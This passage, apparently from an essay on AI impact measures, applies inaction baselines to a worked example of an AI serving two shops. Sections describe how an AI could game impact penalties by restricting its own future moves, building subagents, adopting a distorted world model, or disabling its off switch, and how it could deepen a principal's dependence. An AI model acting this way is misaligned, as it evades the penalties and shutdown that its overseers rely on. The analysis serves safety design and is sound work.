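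Lindner and colleagues suggest forecasting what follows if the agent continues with its current policy, instead of assuming that it goes idle. This forecast would allow the database, the 56 for A and the car trip with a stop at the light. But it depends on the AI keeping to its plan. The driving agent could avoid the penalty by accelerating with a plan to brake. At the light, the car still drives on by default, so the agent could drop the plan, avoid the loss of 1 from braking, and incur no penalty for the collision. The proposal needs a way to bind the AI to its plan, or a penalty for abandoning it.

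Inaction rollouts have an advantage here because they protect A even if someone switches the AI off without warning, such as when the provider goes bankrupt or the AI develops a fault. If A's welfare depends on the AI completing its plan, stopping it harms A just when there may be a good reason to stop it.

A middle course is to judge several steps together. Naiff and Goel point out that if an agent chooses a whole policy for the next τ steps, instead of one action, that policy is compared with an initial inaction baseline that starts now and lasts τ steps. For the shops, this means checking A's total only at the end of each block of years. If A receives 14 a year, its total would be 42 if the AI stopped after two years and 47 if it stopped after three. The plan would therefore pass a check over a three-year block, but A would be 5 short if the AI stopped after the first year and 4 short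 if it stopped after the second.

Someone could insure A against those shortfalls. If the provider deposited 5 with a third party, to go to A if the AI stopped early, A's total after one year would be 41 + 5 = 46. The first step would no longer be negative, and the AI could start. B can't provide the deposit, because B receives only its fallback of 10 and would end up with less than that if A claimed the money. A deposit can also replace trust when the AI promises to retrain A later, if it is large enough to pay someone else for the retraining.

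### A's money and A's independence

Even when every step passes, the rule protects A's total but not what A could earn alone. With the smallest payments of 19, 13, 9 and 5, A always has enough if we count the money it has already received, but what it could earn without the AI still declines.

| After | What A could earn alone in the remaining years | What A would have earned in those years if the AI had never acted | Gap |
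|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 27 | 36 | 9 |
| Year 2 | 14 | 25 | 11 |
| Year 3 | 5 | 13 | 8 |

The extra money A has received by each date equals the gap. After the second year, for example, A has received 32 instead of 21. If A has saved the extra 11, it can leave the AI without being worse off. If A has spent it on a holiday or lost it in a bad investment, it has nothing to make up for the lost skills. In the extreme case, the AI could pay A 46 in the first year and leave it unable to trade at all. The first step would be zero, and the AI could then pay A nothing for the next three years without breaking the rule.

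Declining prospects also weaken A's position in any new bargain. Suppose the shops have 30 to divide each year and split the surplus equally, using what A could earn alone that year as its fallback. A receives 15, 14.5, 13.5 and 12.5, a total of 55.5. If A had kept its skills, its fallbacks would have been 10, 11, 12 and 13, and it would have received 15, 15.5, 16 and 16.5, a total of 63. The 7.5 that A loses goes to B, so B profits from A's decline, and the AI that causes the decline also works for B. A's total is well above 46 either way, so checking only the final total would not reveal the loss.

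Requiring A's stop-now value to stay at or above what A could have earned alone had the AI never acted avoids these problems, because payments can't substitute for skills. This floor may make the service less efficient, since A has to stay in practice by doing some work manually that the AI could do better.

Protecting the stop-now value is not enough either, because an AI could keep A able to trade alone while paying A nothing for four years. The guarantee also has to cover what A receives. If it covers both, and A's prospects after each year remain at 36, 25 and 13, the smallest payments under the step rule are 10, 11, 12 and 13, the same amounts A would have earned each year without the AI. The total is again 46, but A doesn't have to rely on saving a large first-year payment.

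Whether A should insist on both depends on its plans. An owner who intends to close the shop after four years loses little if the shop's skills decline, and may prefer the money early. One who wants to be able to leave the service, or refuse a higher price for it, has more reason to protect the stop-now value, even if that means a lower income while the AI is working.

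## What counts as the AI doing nothing, and who controls the answer

A's stop-now value in year 4, given so far as 5, depends on how the AI stops. It could break off in the middle of an order or leave complete records behind, and it could stop serving one shop while still serving the other. The value of 13 for "had the AI never acted" also depends on what never acting means, because never installing an AI is different from installing one that sits idle. Both inaction baselines therefore need a definition of doing nothing, and the AI can change some of the facts that definition relies on.

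### An absent AI and an idle one

Armstrong and Levinstein define their baseline, an AI that never turns on, by taking a probability distribution over possible worlds and keeping only the worlds where the AI did not start. Those worlds may differ from ours in other ways. If the most likely reason for a failed start were a power cut at shop A, most of the remaining worlds would include that power cut, and A's fallback would include the cost of its spoiled stock. They imagine a start signal that a gas very rarely blocks, which makes the failure an isolated accident. They also mention using counterfactual suppositions instead, if the aim is to measure what the AI causes rather than what its presence reveals.

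A fallback estimated from shops that never had an AI has the same weakness. Some of those shops may have turned the AI down because they were already doing well, and their incomes would then overstate what A would have earned.

Marklund and colleagues also use an absent AI. Their model has a rule for how the world changes after each action the AI could take, and a separate rule for how it changes if nobody deploys the AI. The baseline value is

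V∅ = E[Σₜ γᵗ · r*(Sₜ₊₁)],

where the states S follow the no-AI rule, r* scores each state by the designer's true preferences, and γ gives later steps less weight. In their 48-by-48 grid world, people have already moved the state close to a square they like, and without the AI they would keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the later improvement. A's four-year total of 46 divides in the same way, into 40 from its opening income and 6 from growth.

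The paper adds a second reference value to separate a bad result from a catastrophe. This "orthogonal value" is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, such as one where the state is random at every step. In the grid world it is 0. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η · V⊥ + (1 − η) · V∅,

where V⊥ is the orthogonal value and η lies between 0 and 1. A result of 3.9 in the grid world is therefore halfway to catastrophe. If we put A's orthogonal value at 0, for a shop with no trade, an income of 5 against a baseline of 13 is about 62% of the way. The guarantee registers only that A is below 13, so a scale like this could help to rank violations.

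Krakovna and colleagues define inaction as an AI that is present but takes the null action at every step. Lindner and colleagues point out that this differs slightly from never deploying the AI, because an AI's mere presence can affect its surroundings. Suppose A dismisses its buyer in the week it installs the AI. If the AI then sat idle, A would have neither a buyer nor a working system, and might earn 8 in the first year instead of 10. Using the idle AI as the baseline would lower A's floor by 2 and leave out the harm from installing the system. A principal who wants to know whether joining was a mistake would need to compare its outcome with having no AI at all.

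### Spilled coffee on a winding road

The null action causes more trouble when the AI's job requires continuous control. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the AI is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

With inaction rollouts, the penalty is very small but not zero. Suppose the car would crash two steps after the AI went idle, and let a source of value be 1 while the seats are clean and 0 once coffee or a crash has ruined them. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for spilling the coffee is 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02, compared with 1 in a parked car.

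Comparing against inaction from the start doesn't always help. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that takes over a moving car from a human driver. If the AI had done nothing from that moment on, the car would have crashed, so the initial inaction baseline also includes a crash. If nobody had switched the AI on, the human would still be driving. Naiff and Goel extend the objection to any task that takes a sequence of actions and causes harm if suddenly interrupted.

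Ordering stock is such a task. Suppose the AI keeps A's list of suppliers and negotiated prices, and A would lose the list if the AI stopped. If the AI carelessly loses the list, the loss doesn't count as harm under a guarantee measured against the AI stopping, because A would have been without the list anyway. The more of A's business would fail if the AI stopped, the more of it the AI can damage without breaking the guarantee.

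### A policy instead of inaction

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default for the car, such as following the road, but they expect it to be hard to define one without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts write a policy they know is safe, but this takes time and is not always feasible. They say designers need a way to find a safe default before they can use impact penalties for tasks that need continuous control.

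For shop A, a modest default might be to repeat last month's orders at last month's prices. The AI would keep the shop open without trying to improve it. If this default brought in 8 in year 4, A's fallback would be 8, which is 3 more than if the AI went idle.

But the promise then depends on how good the default is. Laidlaw and others define reward hacking by comparing an AI's policy with a reference policy that the designer is free to choose. Marklund and colleagues object that an AI can do worse than a very good reference policy without doing any harm. If the default is an expert buyer who would earn a shop 20, and the AI earns it 18, the shop counts as worse off even if it could never have afforded the expert.

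A very weak default also causes problems. Researchers often score game-playing AIs against a player that moves at random. Marklund and colleagues expect random moves to change little in the building game Minecraft, so the result would be only slightly below their baseline value. In other settings, random actions could be ruinous. For example, a shop that ordered stock at random would soon fill its storeroom with unwanted goods.

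Designers can also train a model to predict what a trusted person would do and use its predictions as the default. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) study this approach in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Their AI is penalized according to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of its choices differ from those of a base policy. They show theoretically that the penalty does not reliably control an advanced AI if the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of the trusted person's policy. An experiment with a language model gave some evidence that this result matters in practice, although existing systems were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. For A, a prediction of what a careful shopkeeper would order is therefore a less dependable standard than a careful shopkeeper's actual orders.

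Doing nothing could instead mean deferring to a human. Marklund and colleagues report that Vanessa Kosoy proposed this for a setting in which an AI can hand any decision to a person. Her baseline is the expected performance of an AI that always does so. In the car example, the human would drive, provided they were awake and had time to take the wheel.

If the AI always deferred at A, the owner would place every order. If the AI had deferred from the first day, the owner would have kept learning and A's fallback would be close to 13. If it began to defer only in year 4, an out-of-practice owner would have to take over and the fallback would be closer to 5. Deferring avoids the crash, but the designer still has to choose when the comparison begins. With two principals, the designer also has to choose which one the AI defers to. If a supplier has ten crates left and both shops want all of them,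 deferring to A gives a different baseline from deferring to B.

### Overnight withdrawal and handover

The stop-now value needs a definition of stopping that someone could carry out. Suppose the 5 in the original example is based on the AI stopping without warning while A keeps its records. The table adds two other ways of stopping. Its last column shows A's share if the shops have 30 to divide, B's fallback is 10, and they split the surplus equally.

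| How the AI stops | What A could earn alone in year 4 | What A receives out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight, and A loses its records | 2 | 11 |
| Overnight, but A keeps its records | 5 | 12.5 |
| After six months' notice, with the records and some training | 9 | 14.5 |

If we assume a rougher departure, A gets 3.5 less a year and the guaranteed minimum falls from 9 to 2, even though the AI does the same work in every row.

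*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* proposes taking a fallback seriously only if each party would choose its part in it after talks failed. An overnight withdrawal often fails this test. If the provider would give notice in practice, assuming otherwise only weakens A's position. If the contract allows an overnight withdrawal and the provider would use that right, 2 or 5 is the realistic forecast, and A should negotiate a notice period before signing.

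Handover also solves the problem of the lost supplier list. A proper handover would include the list, so losing it reduces what A could earn after a handover, perhaps from 9 to 7, and this counts as a loss of 2 under the guarantee.

But the handover also needs limits. If training continued until A could earn 13 alone, the stop-now fallback would become the never-acted fallback, and a longer handover could raise it further. The contract should therefore state the notice period, which records A receives and in what format, and how many hours of training the AI or someone else provides. A could test the result by running the shop without the AI for one week every quarter. A week can't reveal every problem, but it is better evidence than the AI's own forecast.

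A deposit with a third party can protect A if the provider goes bankrupt without notice, so not every division of income has to account for the worst kind of departure.

### One shop leaves and the other stays

An impact measure for a robot with one owner doesn't have to specify whom the robot stops serving. With two principals, shop A may want to leave while shop B wants to stay. Doing nothing could then mean that the AI stops working for both shops or that it keeps working for B.

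Suppose that A and B sell to the same customers and have 30 to divide in year 4 if both stay. If the AI stopped for both, A would earn 5 and B would earn 10. If only A left, B could use the AI's pricing to win customers from A, so A would earn 3 and B would earn 16. If only B left, A would earn 12 and B would earn 7. An equal split of the surplus gives:

| Fallbacks taken from | A's fallback | B's fallback | Surplus | A receives | B receives |
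|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI stopping for both | 5 | 10 | 15 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| A leaving while the AI serves B | 3 | 16 | 11 | 8.5 | 21.5 |
| B leaving while the AI serves A | 12 | 7 | 11 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Each shop's own departure | 3 | 7 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

A's share ranges from 8.5 to 17.5, although neither shop actually leaves. The last row is closest to the usual meaning of a no-worse-off guarantee, since it compares staying with leaving. But its two fallbacks can't both occur, because 3 is what A would get by leaving while B keeps the AI, and 7 is what B would get by leaving while A keeps it.

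Defining the fallback by A's own departure also weakens the guarantee. If A received 4, it would be above its floor of 3 and would prefer to stay. Yet A would earn 5 if the AI served nobody. A would stay only because the AI would help its rival if A left, and it seems perverse to count A's staying as evidence that it benefits from the AI.

If the AI stopped for everyone as soon as one shop left, A's floor would rise to 5. But A could then take the AI away from B, whose income would fall from 16 to 10. With a thousand principals, any one could end the service for all the others, so this rule could hardly work on a large scale.

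A compromise would let the AI keep serving B after A leaves, but forbid it to use A's records or single out A's customers. Suppose A would then earn 5 and B 13. A would lose the service but would not face a rival using A's own data, and B would keep half of the 6 it would otherwise gain from the AI after A leaves. The guarantee to A would then have to cover what the AI does once A has left and is no longer a principal.

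With three or more principals, what a group can earn also depends on whether the others fight, cooperate or form new teams. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* leaves this problem open.

A textbook model of competition shows how much a producer's fallback can depend on what the others do after it leaves a group. When n independent producers of the same good each choose how much to make, each earns K/(n + 1)², where K depends on demand and costs. Let K be 144. Three producers acting as one earn 144/4 = 36, or 12 each. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the one that left earns 144/9 = 16. If the other two also separate, the one that left earns 144/16 = 9. With a fallback of 16 each, guaranteeing that none of the three is worse off would require 48, more than the 36 they can earn together. With a fallback of 9 each, it would require 27, leaving a surplus of 9.

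Economists have formal tools for such cases. *Stable Coalition Structures* (Abe, 2019) examines four definitions of a stable grouping that Hart and Kurz introduced in 1983. Abe notes that applied work has rarely used them because they involve several intermediate steps. A service contract can settle part of the question more directly by stating what the AI will do for the remaining principals when one leaves.

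### A robot that restricts its own moves

Even a precise definition of inaction can let the AI move its baseline. Armstrong illustrates this with a robot in a grid world with a blue button and a red button. The robot earns a reward of r for reaching the blue button. It is subject to an attainable utility penalty with the stepwise baseline, and the only other goal it tracks is a reward of p for reaching the red button. The robot isn't trying to press the red button, and the penalty depends only on how easily it could.

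A robot n steps from the red button could collect at most pγⁿ for pressing it. Moving from n steps away to m steps away therefore incurs a penalty of p · |γⁿ − γᵐ|. The robot starts 7 steps from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and comes within 3 steps of the red one before moving away. A detour takes 46 steps and goes as far as 30 steps from the red button.

Now suppose that the robot can, at no cost, bar itself from moving south for the next 40 turns. It has to go south to reach the red button, so even the best plan for doing that would now take 43 turns. The robot pays one penalty for this fall in its abilities and then takes the direct route without any further penalty. With γ = 0.8, r = 20 and p = 10, Armstrong's formulas give these results:

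| Plan | Discounted reward | Penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the direct route | 3.36 | 6.05 | −2.69 |
| Take the detour | 0.00 | 4.17 | −4.17 |
| Bar southward moves, then take the direct route | 3.36 | 2.10 | 1.26 |

Without the bar, the penalty outweighs the benefit of walking the route, so the robot does best to stay where it is. Adding the bar leads the robot to walk that route. The robot would never have gone south on it, so the bar changes only what the robot could have done.

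Armstrong uses the example to argue that the stepwise baseline makes an agent time-inconsistent, meaning it has a reason to restrict its own later choices. The advantage of doing so depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the robot would lose 2.83 with the bar and only 0.76 by the direct route, so it would not restrict its moves. The starting-state and initial inaction baselines have a similar weakness. Under these baselines, the comparison robot stays 7 steps from the red button, and the real robot can reduce its penalty by making itself unable to reach the button in fewer than 7 turns.

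An AI that serves two shops, A and B, could restrict A in the same way. Suppose A could earn 9 alone after a handover, B's fallback is 10, and the shops have 30 to divide, so A receives 14.5. The AI then signs a supply contract for A with a cancellation charge of 4, which A owes only if it stops using the AI. A stays and never pays the charge, but its fallback is now 5, so its share falls to 12.5 and B receives 2 more every year. A stepwise penalty would count the fall of 4 once, in the year the AI signs the contract, and B would gain more than that within three years.

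A can protect itself by having its fallback calculated from the exit terms it agreed to at the start. Later changes would count only if A had approved them and knew how they would affect its share.

An AI can also move a baseline without changing anything outside itself. Naiff and Goel point out that the AI uses its own model of the world to compute both the baseline and the deviation from it, so it has an incentive to adopt a model in which its impact looks small. They consider this incentive even stronger than the one to tamper with a reward signal, because a distorted model would also help the AI pursue its goals in the real world. They found little research on the problem. An accountant who works from the shop's books may forecast A's income less accurately than the AI would, but the AI can't improve its record by changing the accountant's forecast.

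A fallback computed from facts the AI controls is not a fixed standard, because the AI may meet it either by treating A well or by making A's alternatives look worse in the calculation.

### Work passed to a second agent

An AI may also get around a limit by building another agent, called a subagent, to act for it. According to Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures*, when a penalty applies to one agent's own abilities, as with relative reachability or attainable utility, a subagent lets the original agent become stronger than the penalty allows, but not weaker.

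This follows because the agent and its subagent together can achieve at least as much as the agent can when the subagent follows a fixed program. Suppose the agent's ability to reach some goal is 10 in the baseline state. After it builds a subagent, its ability is 9 by its own measure, but the pair's ability is 30. If the penalty limits losses of ability to 2, both the agent and the pair pass. If it limits gains to 2, the agent still passes, but the pair has gained 20.

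The subagent can even keep the penalty at zero. With the agent's help, it first cripples the agent until the agent can only do nothing or ask the subagent to pursue a particular goal. The subagent is ready to fulfil each request just well enough to keep the agent's measured ability at the baseline level. The agent then does nothing, and the subagent can gain any amount of power without raising the penalty.

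Naiff and Goel add two conditions. The agent must not control the subagent once the subagent begins to act, and building it must not incur a large penalty. They consider these conditions easy to meet and note that an AI might also persuade a person to act for it.

A floor on A's income doesn't have this gap, because an income of 8 counts as 8 whether the AI, a subagent or an employee caused it. Naiff and Goel make the same point about impact measures that depend only on the state of the world.

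The stop-now value is more vulnerable because it depends on what "the AI" includes. Suppose the AI sets up a separate purchasing program for A that keeps running when A switches off the AI. In a trial week without the AI, A appears able to earn 12 a year alone, but without the program too, A could earn only 5. If A owns the program and can maintain it, 12 is a fair figure. If the AI's provider can withdraw the program, the stop-now value should be calculated with both switched off, which gives 5.

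### A welfare floor and the off switch

The off-switch test by Krakovna and colleagues showed that an impact penalty doesn't always keep an AI removable. The table adds their results for the starting-state baseline and for unreachability. Discounting made no difference for relative reachability.

| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Leaves the switch alone | Leaves the switch alone |
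| Relative reachability and attainable utility, one-sided | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch |
| Relative reachability and attainable utility, two-sided | Leaves the switch alone | Leaves the switch alone |

The one-sided measures fail with the initial inaction baseline because they ignore what the agent gains by staying on. This did not hold in another grid world, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. Krakovna and colleagues think the starting-state versions probably left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible, but Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent, which used a two-sided measure, disabled it.

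A no-worse-off guarantee is one-sided and measures the principals' welfare instead of the AI's abilities, so it does even less to discourage the AI from disabling its off switch. Suppose A's floor is 13, A receives 16.5 with the AI, and A could earn only 5 after switching it off. Shutdown would then leave A 8 below its floor each year. If the AI also counts shortfalls that occur after a shutdown, the guarantee gives it a reason to disable the switch, and that reason grows stronger as A becomes more dependent on the AI.

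Requiring A's stop-now value to be at least 13 removes this reason. But A would then be at or above its floor whether the AI ran or not, so the guarantee would give the AI no reason to prefer being on or off. Any task reward the AI could still earn would then give it a reason to stay on. A might have good reasons to want the AI switched off that A's income doesn't reflect, such as a suspicion that the AI favours B.

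A two-sided penalty on the AI's abilities would discourage it from disabling its off switch directly, but by Armstrong's argument the AI could still build a subagent that has no switch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) treats obedience to an off switch and low impact as separate properties. It criticizes methods that merge all norms into one learned score, because they can't guarantee that either property will prevail when it conflicts with the task. The shops' contract needs a separate rule that the AI must not resist a shutdown or arrange for anything else to resist it. It should apply even when the shutdown would leave a principal below the floor, with a deposit or an insurer covering the shortfall.

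## Rules that combine the baselines, tried on the same cases

A contract can give every fallback a definite value by stating exactly how the AI stops, and still use the wrong fallback. The never-acted fallback lets the AI take back a benefit it provided earlier, as in the rescued vase example, while the stop-now fallback lets it ignore skills that A has lost by relying on it, a fault impact researchers know from the front door example. Most of the repairs they propose keep one of the baselines and change another part of the measure.

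### Payment for as long as a benefit lasts

Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the initial inaction baseline and changing the task reward. In Vase, the agent collects its reward only once. A state-based reward would give the agent a reward at every step while the task stays done, for example 1 for each step with an intact vase. If keeping the vase off the belt incurs a penalty of 0.05β per step, the agent does best to leave it off the belt for any β below 20. On the shopping trip, no reward depends on the door staying open, so the agent still has a reason to close it. A designer can't list everything an agent should avoid, but Krakovna and colleagues think it reasonable to expect a designer to say which effects belong to the task.

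For the shops, this would mean paying the AI's provider a fee for each year that a benefit lasts, such as each year that A's building stands undamaged. The fee would give the provider a reason to protect the building, but A's never-acted fallback would still be 2. An equal split of 30 would therefore still give A only 11, less than the 12 it could earn alone. The AI can take money from A without damaging the building. To prevent that, the fee would have to depend on A keeping the full 12, and a floor of 12 would achieve the same result more simply.

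Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to state-based rewards. A finished state may itself have harmful side effects, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also lead it to ignore those effects. If the provider earns a fee for as long as A keeps a cheap supplier, the AI has a reason to keep that supplier even after the deliveries start arriving spoiled. Many tasks, including ordering and pricing, also have no distinct finished state, so the shops would have to list the benefits they want to keep and decide how much each is worth.

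The last objection is that if an agent keeps earning after it has finished, it loses income when switched off, which gives it a new reason to prevent shutdown. This matters a great deal if the reward trains the AI itself and ends at shutdown, but less if the fee goes to a company, because the shops can keep paying the company after switching the AI off.

### A fresh start after each reward

Another repair restarts the initial inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. The new comparison world starts from the present state, and the agent does nothing from then on. When the agent takes the vase off the belt and collects its reward of 50, the restart replaces a baseline in which the vase breaks with one in which it is safe, so the agent has no reason to undo the rescue. On the shopping trip, the agent earns its reward only at the shop. Until then, the comparison world is one where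 the door stayed shut, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it.

This works only if rewards are rare. Designers often add small rewards for partial progress to speed up learning, and an agent that earned a reward at every step would restart its baseline at every step, which is the same as using the stepwise baseline. The agent also needs an inaction rollout at each restart. If the vase at home is still standing when the agent reaches the shop, but the wind will knock it over a minute later, a restart without a rollout makes the broken vase part of the new baseline.

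Suppose the shops restart the baseline whenever they close their yearly accounts. In the fire case, A's fallback rises from 2 to 12 when the accounts for the year of the rescue close, and the AI can no longer claim the benefit back. But in the dependence case, closing the accounts at the end of year 3 cuts A's fallback for year 4 from 13 to 5. Each restart includes all earlier changes in the new baseline, so it protects the gains the AI has delivered but also locks in any dependence A has built up by that date.

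With 30 to divide, the fall from 13 to 5 moves 4 a year from A to B, so B would pay up to 4 a year to bring the restart forward. The AI might also hurry to finish a task just after A's buyer has left. It would then be acting to influence a later comparison, like the robot in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* that barred its own southward moves. The contract should therefore fix the restart dates in advance.

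### Windows of one to four years

A window restarts the baseline at set times, and Naiff and Goel consider it a possible middle ground between the two inaction baselines. The agent may still undo its own work within the window, and the comparison misses harm that arrives after the window closes.

The table applies windows of different lengths to A. In each window, A must receive at least what it would have earned in those years if the AI had stopped at the start of the window. In the dependence example with two-year windows, for example, A must receive at least 10 + 11 in the first window and 7 + 7 in the second. The fire example covers three years. A would have earned 2, 6 and 12 in those years without the AI, but can earn 12 a year alone once the AI has prevented the fire.

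| Length of each window | Least A can receive in four years of dependence | Least A can receive in three years after the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 31 | 26 |
| 2 years | 35 | 20 |
| 3 years | 38 | 20 |
| 4 years | 46 | 20 |

In the dependence example, A would have earned 46 without the AI, and only the longest window fully protects that amount. After the rescue, A could earn 36 alone, and the shortest window comes closest to protecting that. A longer window protects A better against dependence but protects benefits less, so no single length works for both. Windows suit jobs with a natural end, such as the AI's week-long move of A's stock records into a database.

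### A baseline that keeps the wanted effects

The timing of an effect is a poor guide to whether the AI should leave it in place, since a rescue and a loss of skill can happen in the same year. The causal rule from Lindner and colleagues instead sorts effects by their causes. It protects the children of the goal, which are the effects that the goal directly causes in the causal graph.

Taken literally, this protects only direct effects. It covers the saving from A's new supplier, which is a child of finding the supplier, but not the lease that A signed because of the saving, which is a grandchild. A guarantee should cover such later decisions too, because they make a reversal expensive. The test should still be what the principal wants to keep, not what follows from the AI's goal.

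The result is a mixed baseline, a world with only the effects A wants to keep. If the AI prevented the fire but A's skills declined, cutting what A could earn alone from 15 to 12, the mixed baseline is 15. Neither the never-acted fallback of 2 nor the stop-now fallback of 12 accounts for both the rescue and the lost skills.

But nobody can observe the 15, because no shop has had the help without the dependence. A would also have a strong incentive to describe each good effect as wanted and each bad one as unwanted. And some effects can't be separated. A's owner lost the habit of ordering and gained free evenings for the same reason, so a fallback that includes both the skills and the evenings was never available.

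### Chances in place of a single history

All these baselines compare what happened with one alternative history. Lindner and colleagues note that in chaotic surroundings almost any action leads to a very different history. The penalty is then high for almost every action, and the agent does nothing. If the penalty is given a lower weight, the agent acts but does real harm, which the penalty doesn't separate from chance differences.

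Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice, who wins. They would not call this a high impact, because any number of small things could have swung the result and nobody could have predicted this one. They propose describing the world by a huge number of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai, and comparing probabilities:

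R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|.

Here V is a complete list of values for those facts, X means the AI is on, and ¬X means it is off. The maximum runs over all possible lists. Lindner and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for an agent's actions, averaged over all outside disturbances. In 2021 they knew of no method that used it.

A guarantee needs far fewer facts, only those about each principal's welfare. Suppose B has a 50% chance of opening its second shop, so that without the AI A would earn either 7 or 10. If the AI always leaves A with 7, R is 0.5. If it always brings A 12, R is 1, the largest possible value, even though A is better off than it would have been without the AI, whether or not B opened the shop. A one-sided version corrects this by requiring that, for every level of income, A's chance of falling below that level be no higher with the AI than without it. An AI that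 always brings A 12 meets this requirement, while one that always leaves A with 7 does not.

Even the one-sided version can miss a loss. The AI could arrange for A to earn 10 when B expands and 7 when B doesn't. A's chances of earning each amount are the same as they would have been without the AI, but half the time A earns 3 less because of the AI. Judging the AI separately for each way chance could turn out would reveal the loss, but Krakovna and colleagues know how to do that only in a simulation.

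The shops can combine the two ideas by setting A's fallback separately for events that both shops can observe and the AI does not influence, such as B's expansion, and using probabilities for everything else. A then has no claim if the AI moves a delivery to Tuesday and, as a result, a food critic happens to eat at B's shop instead of A's.

### What the records have to hold

A quantity has the Markov property if the latest state is enough to calculate it. The stepwise baseline has this property because it needs only the previous state. The initial inaction baseline does not, because even in a simple grid world one must know how many steps have passed since the start. This difference affects which learning methods work for an agent and determines what someone has to write down for a guarantee.

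The starting-state fallback needs one figure from the first day. The stop-now fallback needs no history, because the shops can switch the AI off and see what happens. The never-acted fallback needs A's condition on the first day, the time since then and a log of outside events. A restart needs A's condition on the restart date, and the rule that forbids negative steps needs the last closing figure.

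Compensating for dependence requires a history, so the fallback that needs no records can't do it. Suppose two shops could each earn 5 alone today. One was always this weak, while the other would be earning 13 if it had never used the AI. They look the same now, so any rule based only on the present must treat them alike.

*Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) also calls fairness between several stakeholders inherently non-Markovian. It finds that adding memory can often turn such a problem into one that standard methods can solve. For the shops, this memory could be a running account of what each has received. The paper also distinguishes long-term, periodic, anytime and bounded fairness, according to when fairness is assessed. A no-worse-off guarantee must likewise specify when it is assessed.

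Differences in how people discount the future are another reason to keep records. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) shows from a set of plausible axioms that no reward based only on the present can combine objectives that discount the future at different rates. Suppose A's owner gives each year half the weight of the year before, and B's owner gives it nine-tenths. Seen from year 1, year 4 has a weight of 0.125 for A and 0.729 for B. An AI without a record of the elapsed time would give both owners' objectives a weight of 1 when year 4 arrived and abandon the original plan. Pitis offers a practical scheme that needs one extra parameter for each objective.

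If a rule uses history, someone can later choose the version of that history that suits them. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which sets prices for the side effects of an AI's actions, addresses this with a contract. The default action may depend on everything that has happened so far, but the contract fixes in advance how. The operator therefore can't look at the price first and then pick the default that makes the AI's effect look smallest. The contract also names what counts, such as ledgers, databases and legal commitments, and exempts changes that the AI can reverse quickly and cheaply. The two shops could adopt these terms with little change.

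### The higher of two fallbacks

Here are A's three possible fallbacks in the three cases:

| Case | Starting state | Never acted | Stop now | Higher of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence: A's skills have declined | 10 | 13 | 5 | 13 |
| Fire: the AI prevented it | 10 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Competition: B has opened a second shop | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The last column applies a simple rule, which is an original suggestion and does not come from the impact literature. Write N for a principal's never-acted value and S for the stop-now value. The fallback is then

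d = max(N, S).

In the dependence case, A's fallback stays at 13 however much its skills decline. In the fire case, A keeps at least the 12 it could earn by leaving. In the competition case, A's fallback falls to 7, so the AI has no reason to hold B back. Including the starting state in the maximum would raise that fallback to 10 and restore the incentive to interfere.

The rule also makes it less useful for the AI to weaken A's position. If the AI signs a contract that A would lose 4 by cancelling, the stop-now value in the dependence case falls from 5 to 1, but the fallback stays at 13. After the rescue, though, the same contract would lower the fallback from 12 to 8, so A still needs exit terms that the AI can't change.

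### Floors that add up to more than there is

In the dependence case, A's floor is 13 and B's is 10. If the shops have only 20 to divide, no division satisfies both. The never-acted fallback alone leads to the same problem, and here the problem is informative. The shops would have earned 23 without the AI, so the service has cost them 3 between them, and the provider is the obvious party to make up the difference. (If a recession had caused the loss, the never-acted values would have fallen too.)

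The higher-of-two rule can also produce impossible floors when the AI has harmed nobody. Suppose again that A's customers would have gone to B after the fire, so that B would have earned 14 without the AI and can earn 10 if it stops now. A's floor is 12, from a world without a fire, and B's is 14, from a world with one. Together they need 26. The shops would have earned 16 if the AI had never acted and would earn 22 if it stopped now. If the AI brings their joint income to 24, it has improved on both worlds and still can't meet both floors. In general,

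Σ max(Nᵢ, Sᵢ) ≥ max(Σ Nᵢ, Σ Sᵢ),

and the left side is larger whenever one principal does better in the first world and another does better in the second.

The shops could avoid this by using the same world for everyone, the one with the larger total. That would give A 12 and B 10 after the rescue, which seems right, and would leave A's fallback at 13 in the dependence case. But the guarantee would no longer hold for each individual shop. If A had lost skills worth 8 a year while the AI saved B from a fire that would have cost it 10, the stop-now world would have the larger total and A's fallback would be 5.

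### Why B might let A's shop burn

Under the higher-of-two rule, the AI must leave A a benefit for as long as A could keep it without help, however much it took to provide. This can make the other principals reluctant to help A.

Suppose the AI adds 8 a year to what the shops could earn separately, and B could earn 10 alone in every case. If the AI lets the fire happen, the shops earn 2 + 10 + 8 = 20, and splitting the 8 equally gives A 6 and B 14. If it prevents the fire, they earn 30, but A gets all of the extra 10 because its fallback rises from 2 to 12, and B still gets 14. If preventing the fire takes 2 out of the joint income, only 6 is left to split, and B gets 13, which is 1 less than if A's shop burns.

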